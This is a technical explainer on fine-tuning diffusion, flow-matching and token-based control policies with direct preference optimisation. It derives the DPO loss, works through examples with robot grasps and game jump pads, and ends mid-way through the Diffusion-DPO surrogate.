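# Fine-tuning generative policies with direct preference objectives

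## Behaviour models, values and direct preference optimisation

A generative policy is a neural network that controls something, such as a robot arm, a car or a video game character, by imitating recorded behaviour. From enough recordings, it learns the distribution of actions that people or machines took in a given situation, and it acts by sampling from that distribution. Some of these networks produce actions as discrete tokens, the way a language model produces pieces of words. Others, called diffusion and flow-matching policies, turn random noise into an action.

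Like a freshly pretrained language model, such a policy imitates bad examples along with good ones. Developers of language models correct this by having people choose the better of two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that training on such pairs with a single loss function can replace the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that earlier methods needed. The method, known as DPO, spread quickly, and researchers have since applied it to policies that control motion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control*, fine-tuned diffusion policies for simulated robots with a loss related to DPO's. The method has to be adapted because its derivation relies on properties of text that motion often lacks. Explaining which ones requires some vocabulary from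 reinforcement learning, and then the derivation itself.

### A robot with three grasps

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf. The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the mug's position, the angles of the arm's joints and any obstacles. An action, a, is what the robot does in that state. A real controller sends motor commands many times a second, but this example has only three actions: pinching the mug by the rim, gripping it round the body, or taking it by the handle. A policy, π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the policy supplies the next action. The full sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

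A reward is a number that the robot receives after an action, for example 2 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on. A discount factor slightly below 1 usually shrinks later rewards, but this example uses a factor of 1, so the return is either 2 or 0, depending partly on luck. The Q-value averages over that luck. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, defines it as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. If the mug always slips out of a rim grasp, reaches the shelf half the time in a body grip, and always reaches it when the robot holds the handle, the three Q-values are 0, 1 and 2. These values also depend on what the robot does after gripping. If it moved more gently, it would drop fewer mugs, and the Q-value of the body grip would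 rise even though the grip itself was the same.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus V(s), so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. For a robot that uses three grasps with Q-values 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, V(s) is 0.7, and the advantages are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3.

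### What an imitator copies

Probabilities like these come from data. Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded pairs of states and actions, with no rewards at all. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the job as prediction: given the state, predict the action in the recording. *Imitation Learning* (2021), an overview of the field, gives the usual loss as the average negative log-likelihood of the N recorded actions:

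L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ|sₖ)

Suppose the dataset holds 100 recordings of human operators, of whom 50 went for the rim, 30 for the body and 20 for the handle. The policy that reproduces those frequencies has the lowest loss, about 1.03. This pretrained imitator is the behaviour model, μ. A robot with probabilities (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) would put nearly twice as many mugs on the shelf, but its imitation loss would be worse, at 1.36, because the loss does not depend on whether the mug reached the shelf. A bigger network or a longer training run only makes the policy copy the recordings more accurately, including the clumsy half. *Robot Air Hockey* (2024), which describes a testbed for robot learning, names the quality of the dataset as a limit on behavioural cloning, along with the errors that compound when data are scarce.

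Rafailov and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but the code it writes should resemble the rare high-quality code in its training data. If half of all people hold some misconception, a model should be able to identify it without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) made the comparison explicitly in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game in which players start on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads. In 1,000 test runs, the network reached a pad 56% of the time. It used all three and favoured the middle one, much as the human players did. The failures to reach a pad probably had little to do with bad players in the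 data; the researchers suspect a mismatch between the recordings and the test conditions. The spread over three pads, however, is faithful imitation. None of the pads is bad in itself, but the researchers wanted the network to use the same one every time, and it could not learn which one through imitation alone.

### Two senses of "values", one target

So the policy needs a second signal, and "aligning it to values" can mean two things. In work on language models, the values are those of people. The labels are comparisons, which researchers assume reflect a hidden reward r(s,a) that measures how much people like an answer. In reinforcement learning, the values are Q-values, which usually come from a critic, a network trained to estimate them. Chen and colleagues count this difference among the main obstacles between the two fields, since language models get binary preferences while continuous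 control works with scalar scores. The two kinds of values can also rank actions differently. If the handle grasp swings the arm past somebody's face, a person watching may well prefer the body grip, but the Q-value of the handle grasp stays at 2 because the reward only counts mugs on the shelf.

Mathematically, though, both start from the same bargain. Raise the value, and stay close to the pretrained model:

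maximise over π: E[value(s,a)] − β · KL(π‖μ)

The expectation runs over actions drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on actions that μ rarely takes. The coefficient β, the temperature, sets the price of moving away. Chen and colleagues write the objective with Q in the value slot and Rafailov and colleagues write it with r. Either way the solution is

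π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(value(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the imitator's habits and multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with its value. With β = 1 the three grasps come out like this.

| Grasp | μ | Value | μ × exp(value) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
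| Body | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Handle | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The average value rises from 0.7 to 1.35. The robot still pinches the rim 18% of the time, even though that never works, because the objective penalises divergence from μ. A robot that always took the handle would get a value of 2 minus a divergence penalty of 1.61, or 0.39, which is lower than the 0.7 that μ scores without fine-tuning. π* scores 1.03. A smaller β weakens this penalty. At β = 0.5, the robot takes the handle with probability 0.80. At β = 5, that probability is only 0.26, and the rim remains the most likely choice at 0.43.

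Adding the same constant to every value in a state does not change π*, because the resulting factor also appears in Z(s) and cancels. Advantages therefore give exactly the same π* as Q-values. If μ never uses a fourth grasp, π* will not use it either, however high its value, because π* multiplies the probabilities under μ by a weight. Fine-tuning of this kind shifts probability within the support of the behaviour model, the set of actions to which it gives more than negligible probability.

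A Q-value depends on the policy that acts afterwards, unlike a person's preference for a finished answer, which does not depend on which model wrote it. Q-values estimated for the old policy therefore become slightly out of date once fine-tuning changes that policy.

### The route through a reward model

The established way to get from human comparisons to π* is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample pairs of outputs from the model, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred output a higher score. The policy then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable while a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Jelley and colleagues used this type of pipeline to steer their game agent to a single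 jump pad. About 100 comparisons were enough to train a reward model that matched over 90% of the preferences in a held-out test, and the reinforcement learning then took 9,600 episodes, or roughly a day of real-time play. Their labels came from a fixed rule rather than from people, which makes the figure of 100 comparisons optimistic. For large language models, Rafailov and colleagues object that RLHF is fragile and takes a lot of computation, because it requires training several networks and constantly sampling from the policy during training.

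### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO aims at the same target and gets there by algebra. The derivation is the one that Rafailov and colleagues gave. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on training language models after pretraining, spells out the step that they left to an appendix. Their prompt x and answer y correspond to s and a, and their reference policy corresponds to μ. (Developers of language models usually take as reference the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is further imitation training on good examples.)

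Step one is the objective above, with a human reward in the value slot: maximise E[r(s,a)] − β · KL(π‖μ).

Step two finds its optimum. Write the KL term as an expectation over actions from π, divide everything by β and flip the sign. The task is now to minimise

E[ log π(a|s) − log( μ(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the last bracket if that expression summed to 1, but it sums to Z(s). Dividing the expression by Z(s) gives π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(s). The second term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. However, π* can't simply be computed, because it requires Z(s), which is a sum of three numbers for three grasps but a sum over every possible answer when the output is a written answer.

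Step three turns the formula round. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(s,a) = β log( π*(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) + β log Z(s)

For the grasps, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and adding log Z(s) = 1.03 to each gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. A policy and its reference together encode a reward, up to one unknown constant per state. The computable part, β log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function up to a constant in each state, and that such a constant affects neither people's choices nor the best policy.

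Step four brings in the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person picks action a⁺ over action a⁻:

P(a⁺ ≻ a⁻ | s) = σ( r(s,a⁺) − r(s,a⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With the rewards above, people would pick the handle over the rim 88% of the time and the handle over the body 73% of the time. Now substitute the expression from step three for both rewards. Each contains the same β log Z(s), and the subtraction removes it. The sum that nobody could compute is gone. What remains is to put a trainable policy π in the place of π* and to make the observed choices as probable as possible:

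L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(a⁺|s)/μ(a⁺|s) ) − β log( π(a⁻|s)/μ(a⁻|s) ) ) ]

Computing the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss for each preference pair requires four log-likelihoods, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model. Lambert's code for the loss is four lines long.

Training starts with π as an exact copy of μ. Both ratios are then 1, both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, for every pair and every β. An initial loss noticeably different from 0.693 usually means there is a bug. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the loss should not fall to zero. Even at π*, the average loss for handle against rim is about 0.37, because people pick the rim 12% of the time. If the labels for a pair always agree, the loss can keep falling as the gap between the two ratios widens, which is one way a policy can collapse.

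Each gradient step raises the log-likelihood of a⁺ and lowers that of a⁻, weighted by σ(implicit reward of a⁻ minus implicit reward of a⁺). The weight starts at one half, then grows for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and shrinks for the others. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause a language model to degenerate.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the DPO model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the job. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO's lead is small and comes from one task, and the stronger argument for it is that it was much simpler to run.

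Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute that the two methods are equivalent in general. They point out that π* can itself give the rejected action the higher probability, which happens whenever μ favours a⁻ so strongly that log(μ(a⁺|s)/μ(a⁻|s)) falls below −(r(s,a⁺) − r(s,a⁻))/β. In the grasp example at β = 5, body against rim has a log-ratio of −0.51 under μ, the difference in reward adds only 0.2, and π* still takes the rim more often, 0.43 to 0.31. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases. That seems too strong, because the substitution in step four is an identity that holds whichever action π* ranks first, and they grant that RLHF ends up with the same wrong order. But their practical warning stands. A falling DPO loss means that the policy has moved towards the preferred actions relative to μ, but it does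 not show which action is now more probable. Such reversals are not rare for a behaviour model trained on mostly poor recordings.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation of direct preference optimisation assumes several conditions with little discussion, because they hold naturally for language models. Any of them may fail when the policy controls a robot, a car or a game character.

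1. Both answers respond to the same prompt. Z(s) cancels only because s is the same on both sides. Two recordings of a robot with a mug rarely begin with the mug in exactly the same place, and then two different unknown constants stay in the loss. A simulator can restart from an identical state. A kitchen can do so only roughly.

2. The likelihoods are computable. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the product is the probability of the answer. A standard diffusion policy offers no such number: as Chen and colleagues explain, it estimates the gradient of the log-density and not the density itself. Gaussian policies do have a simple formula, but when Chen and colleagues tried to align them this way, the result was worse than plain behavioural cloning.

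3. No environment responds while the answer is under way. Every token in a written answer is the model's own choice. In a trajectory the policy supplies the actions and the world supplies the states, so its probability mixes factors π(a|s) with factors p(s′|s,a) over which the policy has no control. Somebody who compares one lucky body grip with one handle grasp sees two mugs on the shelf and has no reason to prefer either. Labels on trajectories record luck along with skill.

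4. People choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, from a single reward that they all share. This is an idealisation for text too, and it becomes a different question altogether when the labels come from a critic or a rule.

5. The reference already contains good behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues sample their pairs from the reference where they can. Where they have only other people's pairs, they first train a reference on the preferred answers, so that the data are not foreign to it. Chen and colleagues likewise name a powerful pretrained model, one that captures the diverse behaviours in its dataset, as a prerequisite on a par with computable likelihoods. The formula for π* shows why. If μ took the handle once in a million attempts, a value of 2 at β = 1 would make that grasp about seven times likelier relative to the rim, and the robot would go on dropping mugs.

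## Pretraining the behaviour model and what it makes possible

Preference fine-tuning only changes how often a policy produces behaviours it learned in pretraining. A high success rate after pretraining is therefore not enough. In every state that matters, the pretrained model must also at least occasionally produce the behaviour people will later prefer.

### A fourth grasp

Suppose the robot with the mug has a fourth option, which is to hook a finger inside the mug and carry a saucer along with it, for a reward of 5. At β = 1, the weight exp(value/β) in the formula for π* is about 148 for the hook and 7.4 for the handle. If the behaviour model μ hooks the mug once in a thousand attempts, and grasps the rim that much less often, the grasps are distributed as follows.

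| Grasp | μ | Value | μ × exp(value) | π* | π* if μ never hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.499 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Body | 0.300 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Handle | 0.200 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Hook | 0.001 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

After fine-tuning, the robot uses the hook about fifty times as often as before, but it still uses the handle ten times as often as the hook. If μ had used the hook in 1% of attempts, fine-tuning would have raised that share to 35%. Lowering β to 0.5 also helps, raising the hook's share from 0.1% to 62%. But a low β gives the same boost to any rare action whose value the critic has overestimated. And if μ never uses the hook, the fine-tuned policy won't use it at any β.

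Real networks rarely assign a behaviour exactly zero probability, so the practical limit is how often it turns up in samples. If developers draw pairs of grasps from μ for people to compare, only about two pairs in a thousand will include the hook, and the labels on the other 998 won't show whether people prefer it.

An imitator can also miss something that its teachers do. If human operators hook the mug once in a thousand attempts, 100 recordings have about a 90% chance of containing no hook, and the best fit to those recordings then gives hooking a probability of zero. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result: in some tasks with too few demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy limited to actions the imitator might take falls short of the demonstrator by a fixed margin. Further training on the imitator's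 own attempts can't fix this, because the missing actions never occur in them.

The obvious remedy is to mix in some random actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this is expensive: the noise has to be slight to keep the robot competent, and then a useful action may take a vast number of samples to appear. They add randomness only where the data are thin. When the actions are countable, this amounts to adding one imaginary recording of each action. Counts of 50, 30, 20 and 0 become 51, 31, 21 and 1, so the hook gets just under 1%, while in a state with 10,000 recordings the addition hardly matters. (The full method blends this estimate with the plain imitator, which makes the effect smaller.)

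For continuous actions, they train several networks on resampled versions of the data and add noise to the training actions according to how much the networks disagree. On a simulated lifting task where a critic chose the best of several sampled actions, the robot succeeded 74% of the time after this pretraining and 59% after plain imitation. They tested reinforcement learning and critics but not DPO, though any method that reweights the imitator's actions faces the same limit.

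### Two ways round an obstacle

Support also depends on what kind of distribution the network can represent. Suppose a robot hand has to get past a post 10 cm wide. In half of the recordings it passes 10 cm to the left of the post's centre, and in the other half 10 cm to the right, always to within about a centimetre. A Gaussian policy, which outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, fits these data best with its mean at the post's centre and a standard deviation of about 10 cm.

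| Sideways movement | Recordings | Gaussian policy | Policy with two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 cm left | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| Less than 5 cm either way (hits the post) | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| More than 5 cm right | 50% | 31% | 50% |

The Gaussian policy's most likely action is to go straight ahead, which no operator ever chose. Its density there is 1.6 times its density on either recorded route. This is a problem for fine-tuning as well as imitation, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference whose most likely action causes a collision. The Gaussian policy's limited expressiveness is one reason Chen and colleagues turned to diffusion policies.

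*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested almost exactly this set-up, with 100 demonstrations of pushing an object past an obstacle, half on each side. A network trained to minimise squared error, which amounts to predicting the mean, pushed the object straight into the obstacle. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent with a Gaussian policy hardly moved when placed between symmetrically arranged goals, while one with a diffusion policy headed for different goals on different attempts.

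Gaussian policies can sometimes handle a fork. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) constructs an example in which 128 runs from the same starting point split between the two sides of an obstacle. Small random movements take the agent slightly left or right, and from its new position the mean action leads further round that side. This requires many small decisions before the fork, but a policy that outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of consecutive actions, may have to choose the whole route in a single draw.

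Token-based policies avoid the averaging by dividing the range of movement into bins and giving each bin its own probability, so the distribution can have two peaks with nothing between them. A diffusion policy starts from a random vector and removes noise step by step, and some starting vectors end in a left turn and others in a right turn. Flow-matching policies also turn different starting noise into different routes, by moving it along a learned velocity field. Once the model includes both routes, fine-tuning on preferences can shift probability from one to the other. If the right-hand route has a reward of 2 and the left-hand route 0, fine-tuning at β = 1 sends the hand right 88% of the time and never into the post.

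### Whether trained policies keep both routes

*Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method to robot control, reported that its policy learned two ways of pushing a block and committed to one of them in each run. Later work casts doubt on how general this is. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues compared flow-matching policies with networks of the same architecture that predict a single action. Across 28 benchmarks, the two did about equally well, except on a few tasks that demand high precision. The researchers also drew repeated samples in states chosen for their ambiguity, such as one where the robot can push a T-shaped block round from either side, and found a single cluster of actions. When they replaced each action with the average of many samples, success on the T-shaped block fell only from 97% to 95%. It should have fallen much further if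 the policy had learned two distinct routes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies on the same task, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. On average, a policy still turned the block in its favoured direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The favoured direction varied from one training run to the next. Because the training data contained both directions equally, this rules out a lack of real forks in the benchmark data as the explanation.

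Zhang and colleagues computed a denoiser directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, and it kept both directions in roughly equal shares. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the network learns, not in diffusion itself. Ordinary training pairs each action with random noise, so two nearly identical noisy inputs may come from opposite turns, and the network learns a prediction somewhere in between. Matching the actions in each batch to nearby noise vectors multiplied the share of the rarer direction by 6 to 14.6 on three simulated tasks.

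Many routes create a further difficulty. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot put substantial probability on many well-separated peaks. The map must either change abruptly somewhere or send some of the noise to actions between the peaks. In the example with the post, those actions are collisions.

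So a developer can't assume that a policy produces both routes just because it is a diffusion policy. If it has collapsed onto the left-hand route, the right-hand one is as hard to recover as the missing hook.

### Three jump pads

The *Bleeding Edge* experiment by Jelley and colleagues also shows what each stage of training contributes. Their behaviour model is a transformer with 103 million parameters, similar in design to GPT-2. It takes in about three seconds of play as 32 small images and outputs a setting for each of 12 buttons and two joysticks. Each joystick axis is divided into 11 positions, which makes the model a token-based policy.

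After roughly one pass through the recordings, this agent reached a pad in 56% of episodes, while random button presses never reached one. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) using 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, all with the character used for testing. Success rose to 89%, and the agent spread its visits more evenly over the pads. The SFT took less than an hour on four graphics processors, compared with about four days on eight for pretraining.

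To test whether pretraining on the 9,875 hours of ordinary play was necessary, the researchers trained a network of the same size on the 300 runs alone. It failed to reach a pad about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. It also went to the left pad in fewer than 10% of runs, although a third of its training runs ended there. The pretrained agent went there in over 30% of runs.

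The researchers also noticed that when a pretrained agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it could turn round and try again. Agents without pretraining kept running into the wall, and the selected runs contained no such recoveries. The researchers acknowledge that this is anecdotal, but one reason for the gap may be that a broad dataset includes mistakes and what players did next.

The next goal was an agent that always used one particular pad. Training towards the left pad worked, but training towards the right pad, which looks no harder, reached a success rate of only about 40% after a day of play. The starting positions explained the difference. Players begin at one of four spawn points, and only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's runs to the right pad had begun on the right-hand side. Since the agent visited the pads fairly evenly, fewer than one in a hundred of its runs from the right-hand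 spawns ended at the right pad. It would therefore almost never earn the reward in the half of episodes that began there.

The formula for π* and the notion of support both apply to each state separately. Across all episodes, the agent reached the right pad often enough, but from the right-hand spawns it had almost stopped doing so, even though the 300 selected runs were split equally among the pads.

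The researchers tested this explanation by skipping SFT and aligning the base agent directly. The results for the two sides were then more similar, but learning was slower and the final success rates were lower. A better remedy was to keep SFT and add another round of imitation before reinforcement learning, using the 20% of sampled runs that the reward model scored highest. The agent then learned to use the right pad within the same training budget.

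Jelley and colleagues used a reward model and online reinforcement learning, so their results are evidence about the stages of training, not about DPO. Their synthetic preferences ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad, and those above runs that reached none, with ties broken in favour of the faster run. In an appendix, they describe DPO as a promising direction that could remove the reward model and the online training, but they leave open how much online learning agents need. The problem with the right-hand spawns would probably be worse for DPO on a fixed set of pairs. An online learner that reaches the right pad once by luck becomes slightly more likely to reach it again and can build on that, whereas DPO can't add such a run to a fixed dataset that lacks one.

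### Choosing the data and the SFT stage

The *Bleeding Edge* results favour training on broad data first and selected data second. Robotics developers have taken a similar approach. π₀ is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a network pretrained on images and text. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), its developers pretrained it on varied data from many robots for robustness and recovery, then trained it on curated data for precision. A broad pretrained model can also reduce the number of labels needed later. Chen and colleagues kept about 95% of their method's performance on simulated walking tasks with 1% of the labelled data.

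When μ is pretrained on broad data, it picks up bad behaviours along with useful ones, and fine-tuning makes the bad ones rarer without removing them. Recordings of mistakes are worth keeping when they show a recovery, and less worth keeping when they show only the mistake.

An SFT stage is most useful when the base model fails so often that people would spend much of their time comparing two failures. At a success rate of 56%, both runs in a random pair fail about 19% of the time. At 89%, that falls to about 1%. But the model after SFT normally becomes the reference for DPO, so any behaviour that SFT has removed is missing from μ. Balancing the selected examples over starting states as well as outcomes should reduce this risk. With four spawn points and three pads, 300 runs would give 25 per combination.

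Longer pretraining can squeeze out behaviour too. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts from the same starting condition succeeds. If q(c) is the chance of success in a single attempt from condition c, then

pass@k = E[ 1 − (1 − q(c))ᵏ ]

where the average runs over starting conditions. Take one policy that succeeds half the time from everywhere, and another that always succeeds from half of the starting conditions and never from the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10 the first scores 0.999 and the second still 0.5, and on the hopeless half of the conditions the second policy has no good behaviour for fine-tuning to strengthen.

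In Sun and colleagues' simulated tasks, pass@k for large k peaked early in pretraining and could then fall while pass@1 was still improving. They compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one from the same run that had a similar pass@1. They collected the same number of attempts from each, kept the successes, and trained a new policy on these together with the original data. On a task of tidying away a mug, the new policy succeeded 56% of the time when the attempts came from the earlier checkpoint and 50% when they came from the final one. The earlier checkpoint was also a better starting point for SFT and for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues did not try DPO. Whether a much earlier checkpoint with a lower pass@1 did better than the final one depended on the task and the training budget.

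### Testing support by sampling

All of this can be checked before anyone labels preference pairs. The easiest test, which needs no robot, is to fix one observation where several actions make sense, draw a few dozen actions from the policy, and see whether they form one cluster or several. Zhang and colleagues used this test to reveal the collapse onto one direction.

The second test is to run the policy repeatedly from the same starting state, as in pass@k. For preference fine-tuning, the test should count how often the policy shows the behaviour the labels are meant to favour, such as reaching the right pad from a right-hand spawn, rather than how often it succeeds in general. Each kind of starting state needs a separate count, because averaging across them would hide the problem in *Bleeding Edge*.

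The number of samples limits which behaviours such a test can detect. If a behaviour never appears in n independent attempts, its true rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 attempts without a hook, for example, the rate of hooks is probably under 1%. A 95% chance of seeing a grasp that occurs once in a thousand attempts requires about 3,000 attempts. That is feasible in a simulator, but 50 attempts may be the practical limit on a real robot, and a test that small can miss a behaviour with a rate of up to 6%.

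When repeated runs are impractical, Sun and colleagues choose a checkpoint using recordings held back from training. For each recording, they sample many actions from the policy and measure how far each is from the recorded action. The closest samples indicate whether the policy can still produce good actions, and the more distant ones indicate how reliable it is. Their rule picks the checkpoint that best balances the two. On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, the rule picked epoch 46 out of 200. That checkpoint beat the final one by 10% on single attempts and by 20% when the measure was at least one success in five attempts, although the comparison covered only 20 starting positions.

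The next step depends on how often the wanted behaviour appears in the model's samples. If it appears in one sample out of ten, random pairs will contain it often enough for people to express a preference. If it appears in one out of a hundred, training the model to imitate the few good samples first, as Jelley and colleagues did with their top 20%, and then sampling again is probably better. If it never appears, the money for labels is better spent on demonstrations.

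## Computing action likelihoods for token, diffusion and flow policies

The four log-likelihoods in the DPO loss take very little computation to get from a language model. For a robot policy, they may be exact, approximate or available only with heavy computation, depending on how the policy produces actions. However, the loss uses only differences between the four, so a substitute that is off by the same constant for both actions in a pair works just as well as a true log-likelihood.

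### Token policies

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model (VLA) with 7 billion parameters, describes each movement of a robot arm by seven numbers and divides the range of each number into 256 bins. An action is then a string of seven tokens, and its log-likelihood is a sum, as in a language model:

log π(a|s) = Σᵢ log π(tokenᵢ | s, earlier tokens)

The developer feeds the recorded tokens into the network and reads off the probability of each. This takes a single forward pass because the tokens are already known, so the network can score them all in parallel.

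The summed log-ratio grows with the length of the action. If the reference gives each of the seven tokens a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives each 0.95, the log-ratio is 0.38. For a chunk of ten movements, or 70 tokens, the same probabilities give 3.8. A developer who changes the chunk length therefore has to retune β.

This likelihood is exact for the binned action, but binning has already discarded some detail of the original movement. Bins that divide a 20 cm range are about 0.8 mm wide, so rounding to the middle of a bin moves the hand by up to 0.4 mm. That is harmless for putting a mug on a shelf but could matter for inserting a plug. If people prefer one of two movements that fall into the same bins, the two have identical tokens, so the loss for that pair stays at 0.693 and the policy learns nothing from the label. The joystick bins of the *Bleeding Edge* agent are much coarser.

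The likelihood also treats bins as unrelated categories. Raising the probability of bin 128 does not by itself raise the probability of bin 129, even though the two bins represent almost the same movement. Any generalisation between neighbouring bins has to come from the network.

### What a diffusion policy learns

To train a diffusion policy, a developer takes a recorded action a, mixes it with random noise ε from a standard normal distribution, and trains the network to predict the noise:

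a_t = α_t a + σ_t ε

loss = E ‖ε_μ(a_t|s,t) − ε‖²

The noise level t runs from 0, where a_t is the recorded action, to a maximum, where a_t is almost entirely noise. The coefficients α_t and σ_t are fixed in advance.

The robot hand passes a post on the left (a = −1) or on the right (a = 1), equally often. With α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and a noise value of −0.5, the right-hand action becomes 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The network receives 0.5 and should output the noise value, −0.5. But a left-hand action with a noise value of 2.17 would also have become 0.5. Such a large noise value is rare, so given an input of 0.5, the right-hand action has a probability of about 90%. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two noise values weighted by their probabilities, about −0.24.

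Dividing this average by −σ_t gives 0.40, which is exactly the slope of the log-density of noisy actions at 0.5. The slope is positive because actions become more common towards the right. In general, a perfectly trained noise predictor equals −σ_t times the gradient of the log-density. The policy needs only this gradient to produce an action, since each denoising step moves towards denser regions.

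But DPO needs the value of the density, and you can't tell which of two peaks is higher from the slopes near them. Once the noise is small, the gradient close to the right-hand route is the same whether 50% or 5% of the recordings went that way. Comparing the two routes would require adding up the slopes from one to the other, across a region with no recordings, where the network's predictions are least reliable.

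Sampling from a diffusion or flow-matching policy can be written as a differential equation that carries noise to an action, and the action's exact likelihood can be calculated from how much the equation stretches or compresses space along the way. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is impractical for DPO. Each step of solving the equation requires the divergence of the velocity, a sum with one derivative for each number in the action. A chunk of ten movements with seven numbers each has 70 numbers, so ten steps require 700 derivatives for a single likelihood. Estimates from a few random directions take less computation but are noisy. Training would also have to differentiate through the whole calculation, and the gradients can vanish or explode. For this reason, according to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), fine-tuning such policies on recorded data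 typically relies on surrogates or specialised procedures.

### The Diffusion-DPO surrogate

In 2023, Wallace and colleagues proposed the best-known surrogate, Diffusion-DPO, for models that generate images. It replaces each log-likelihood with a lower bound that takes little compute to estimate.

Call the sequence of noisier and noisier versions of an action its path, h = (a₁, …, a_T). The noising process q(h|a) produces such a path from a clean action. The policy runs the other way, from a_T down to the action, and so it assigns a probability π(a,h|s) to the action and the path together. The log-likelihood of the action then splits into two parts:

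log π(a|s) = B_π(a) + G_π(a)

B_π(a) = E_q[ log π(a,h|s) − log q(h|a) ]

G_π(a) = KL( q(h|a) ‖ π(h|a,s) )

The gap G is never negative, so B is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, known as the variational bound. The same split holds for μ. Subtracting one from the other gives

log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) = B_π(a) − B_μ(a) + [ G_π(a) − G_μ(a) ]

Diffusion-DPO makes its approximation by dropping the bracketed term. At the start of training, π equals μ, so the two gaps cancel and the error is zero. As the policy moves away from the reference, the error can grow in either direction, because the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound.

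The rest is easier to justify. The terms log q(h|a) cancel between B_π and B_μ. Both networks start from the same random noise, so what remains is a sum over T denoising steps of log( π(a_{t−1}|a_t,s)/μ(a_{t−1}|a_t,s) ). Each step is a Gaussian whose log-density is minus a squared distance, and on average the log-ratio for one step reduces to a difference between two noise-prediction errors:

−λ_t ( ‖ε_π(a_t|s,t) − ε‖² − ‖ε_μ(a_t|s,t) − ε‖² )

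where λ_t depends only on the noise level. A training step would still have to evaluate all T noise levels for every pair. Instead, it picks one level at random and multiplies the result by T. Because −log σ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average loss over random levels is at least as large as the loss on the full sum. Training therefore minimises an upper bound, which is a safer kind of error than dropping the gaps.

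Write d_π⁺ for the policy's noise-prediction error on the preferred action, d_μ⁺ for the reference's, and d_π⁻ and d_μ⁻ for the errors on the rejected action. In the form given in *ColorFLUX* (2026), which applies the method to colourising old photographs, the loss is

L = −E log σ( −(β/2) · [ (d_π⁺ − d_μ⁺) − (d_π⁻ − d_μ⁻) ] )

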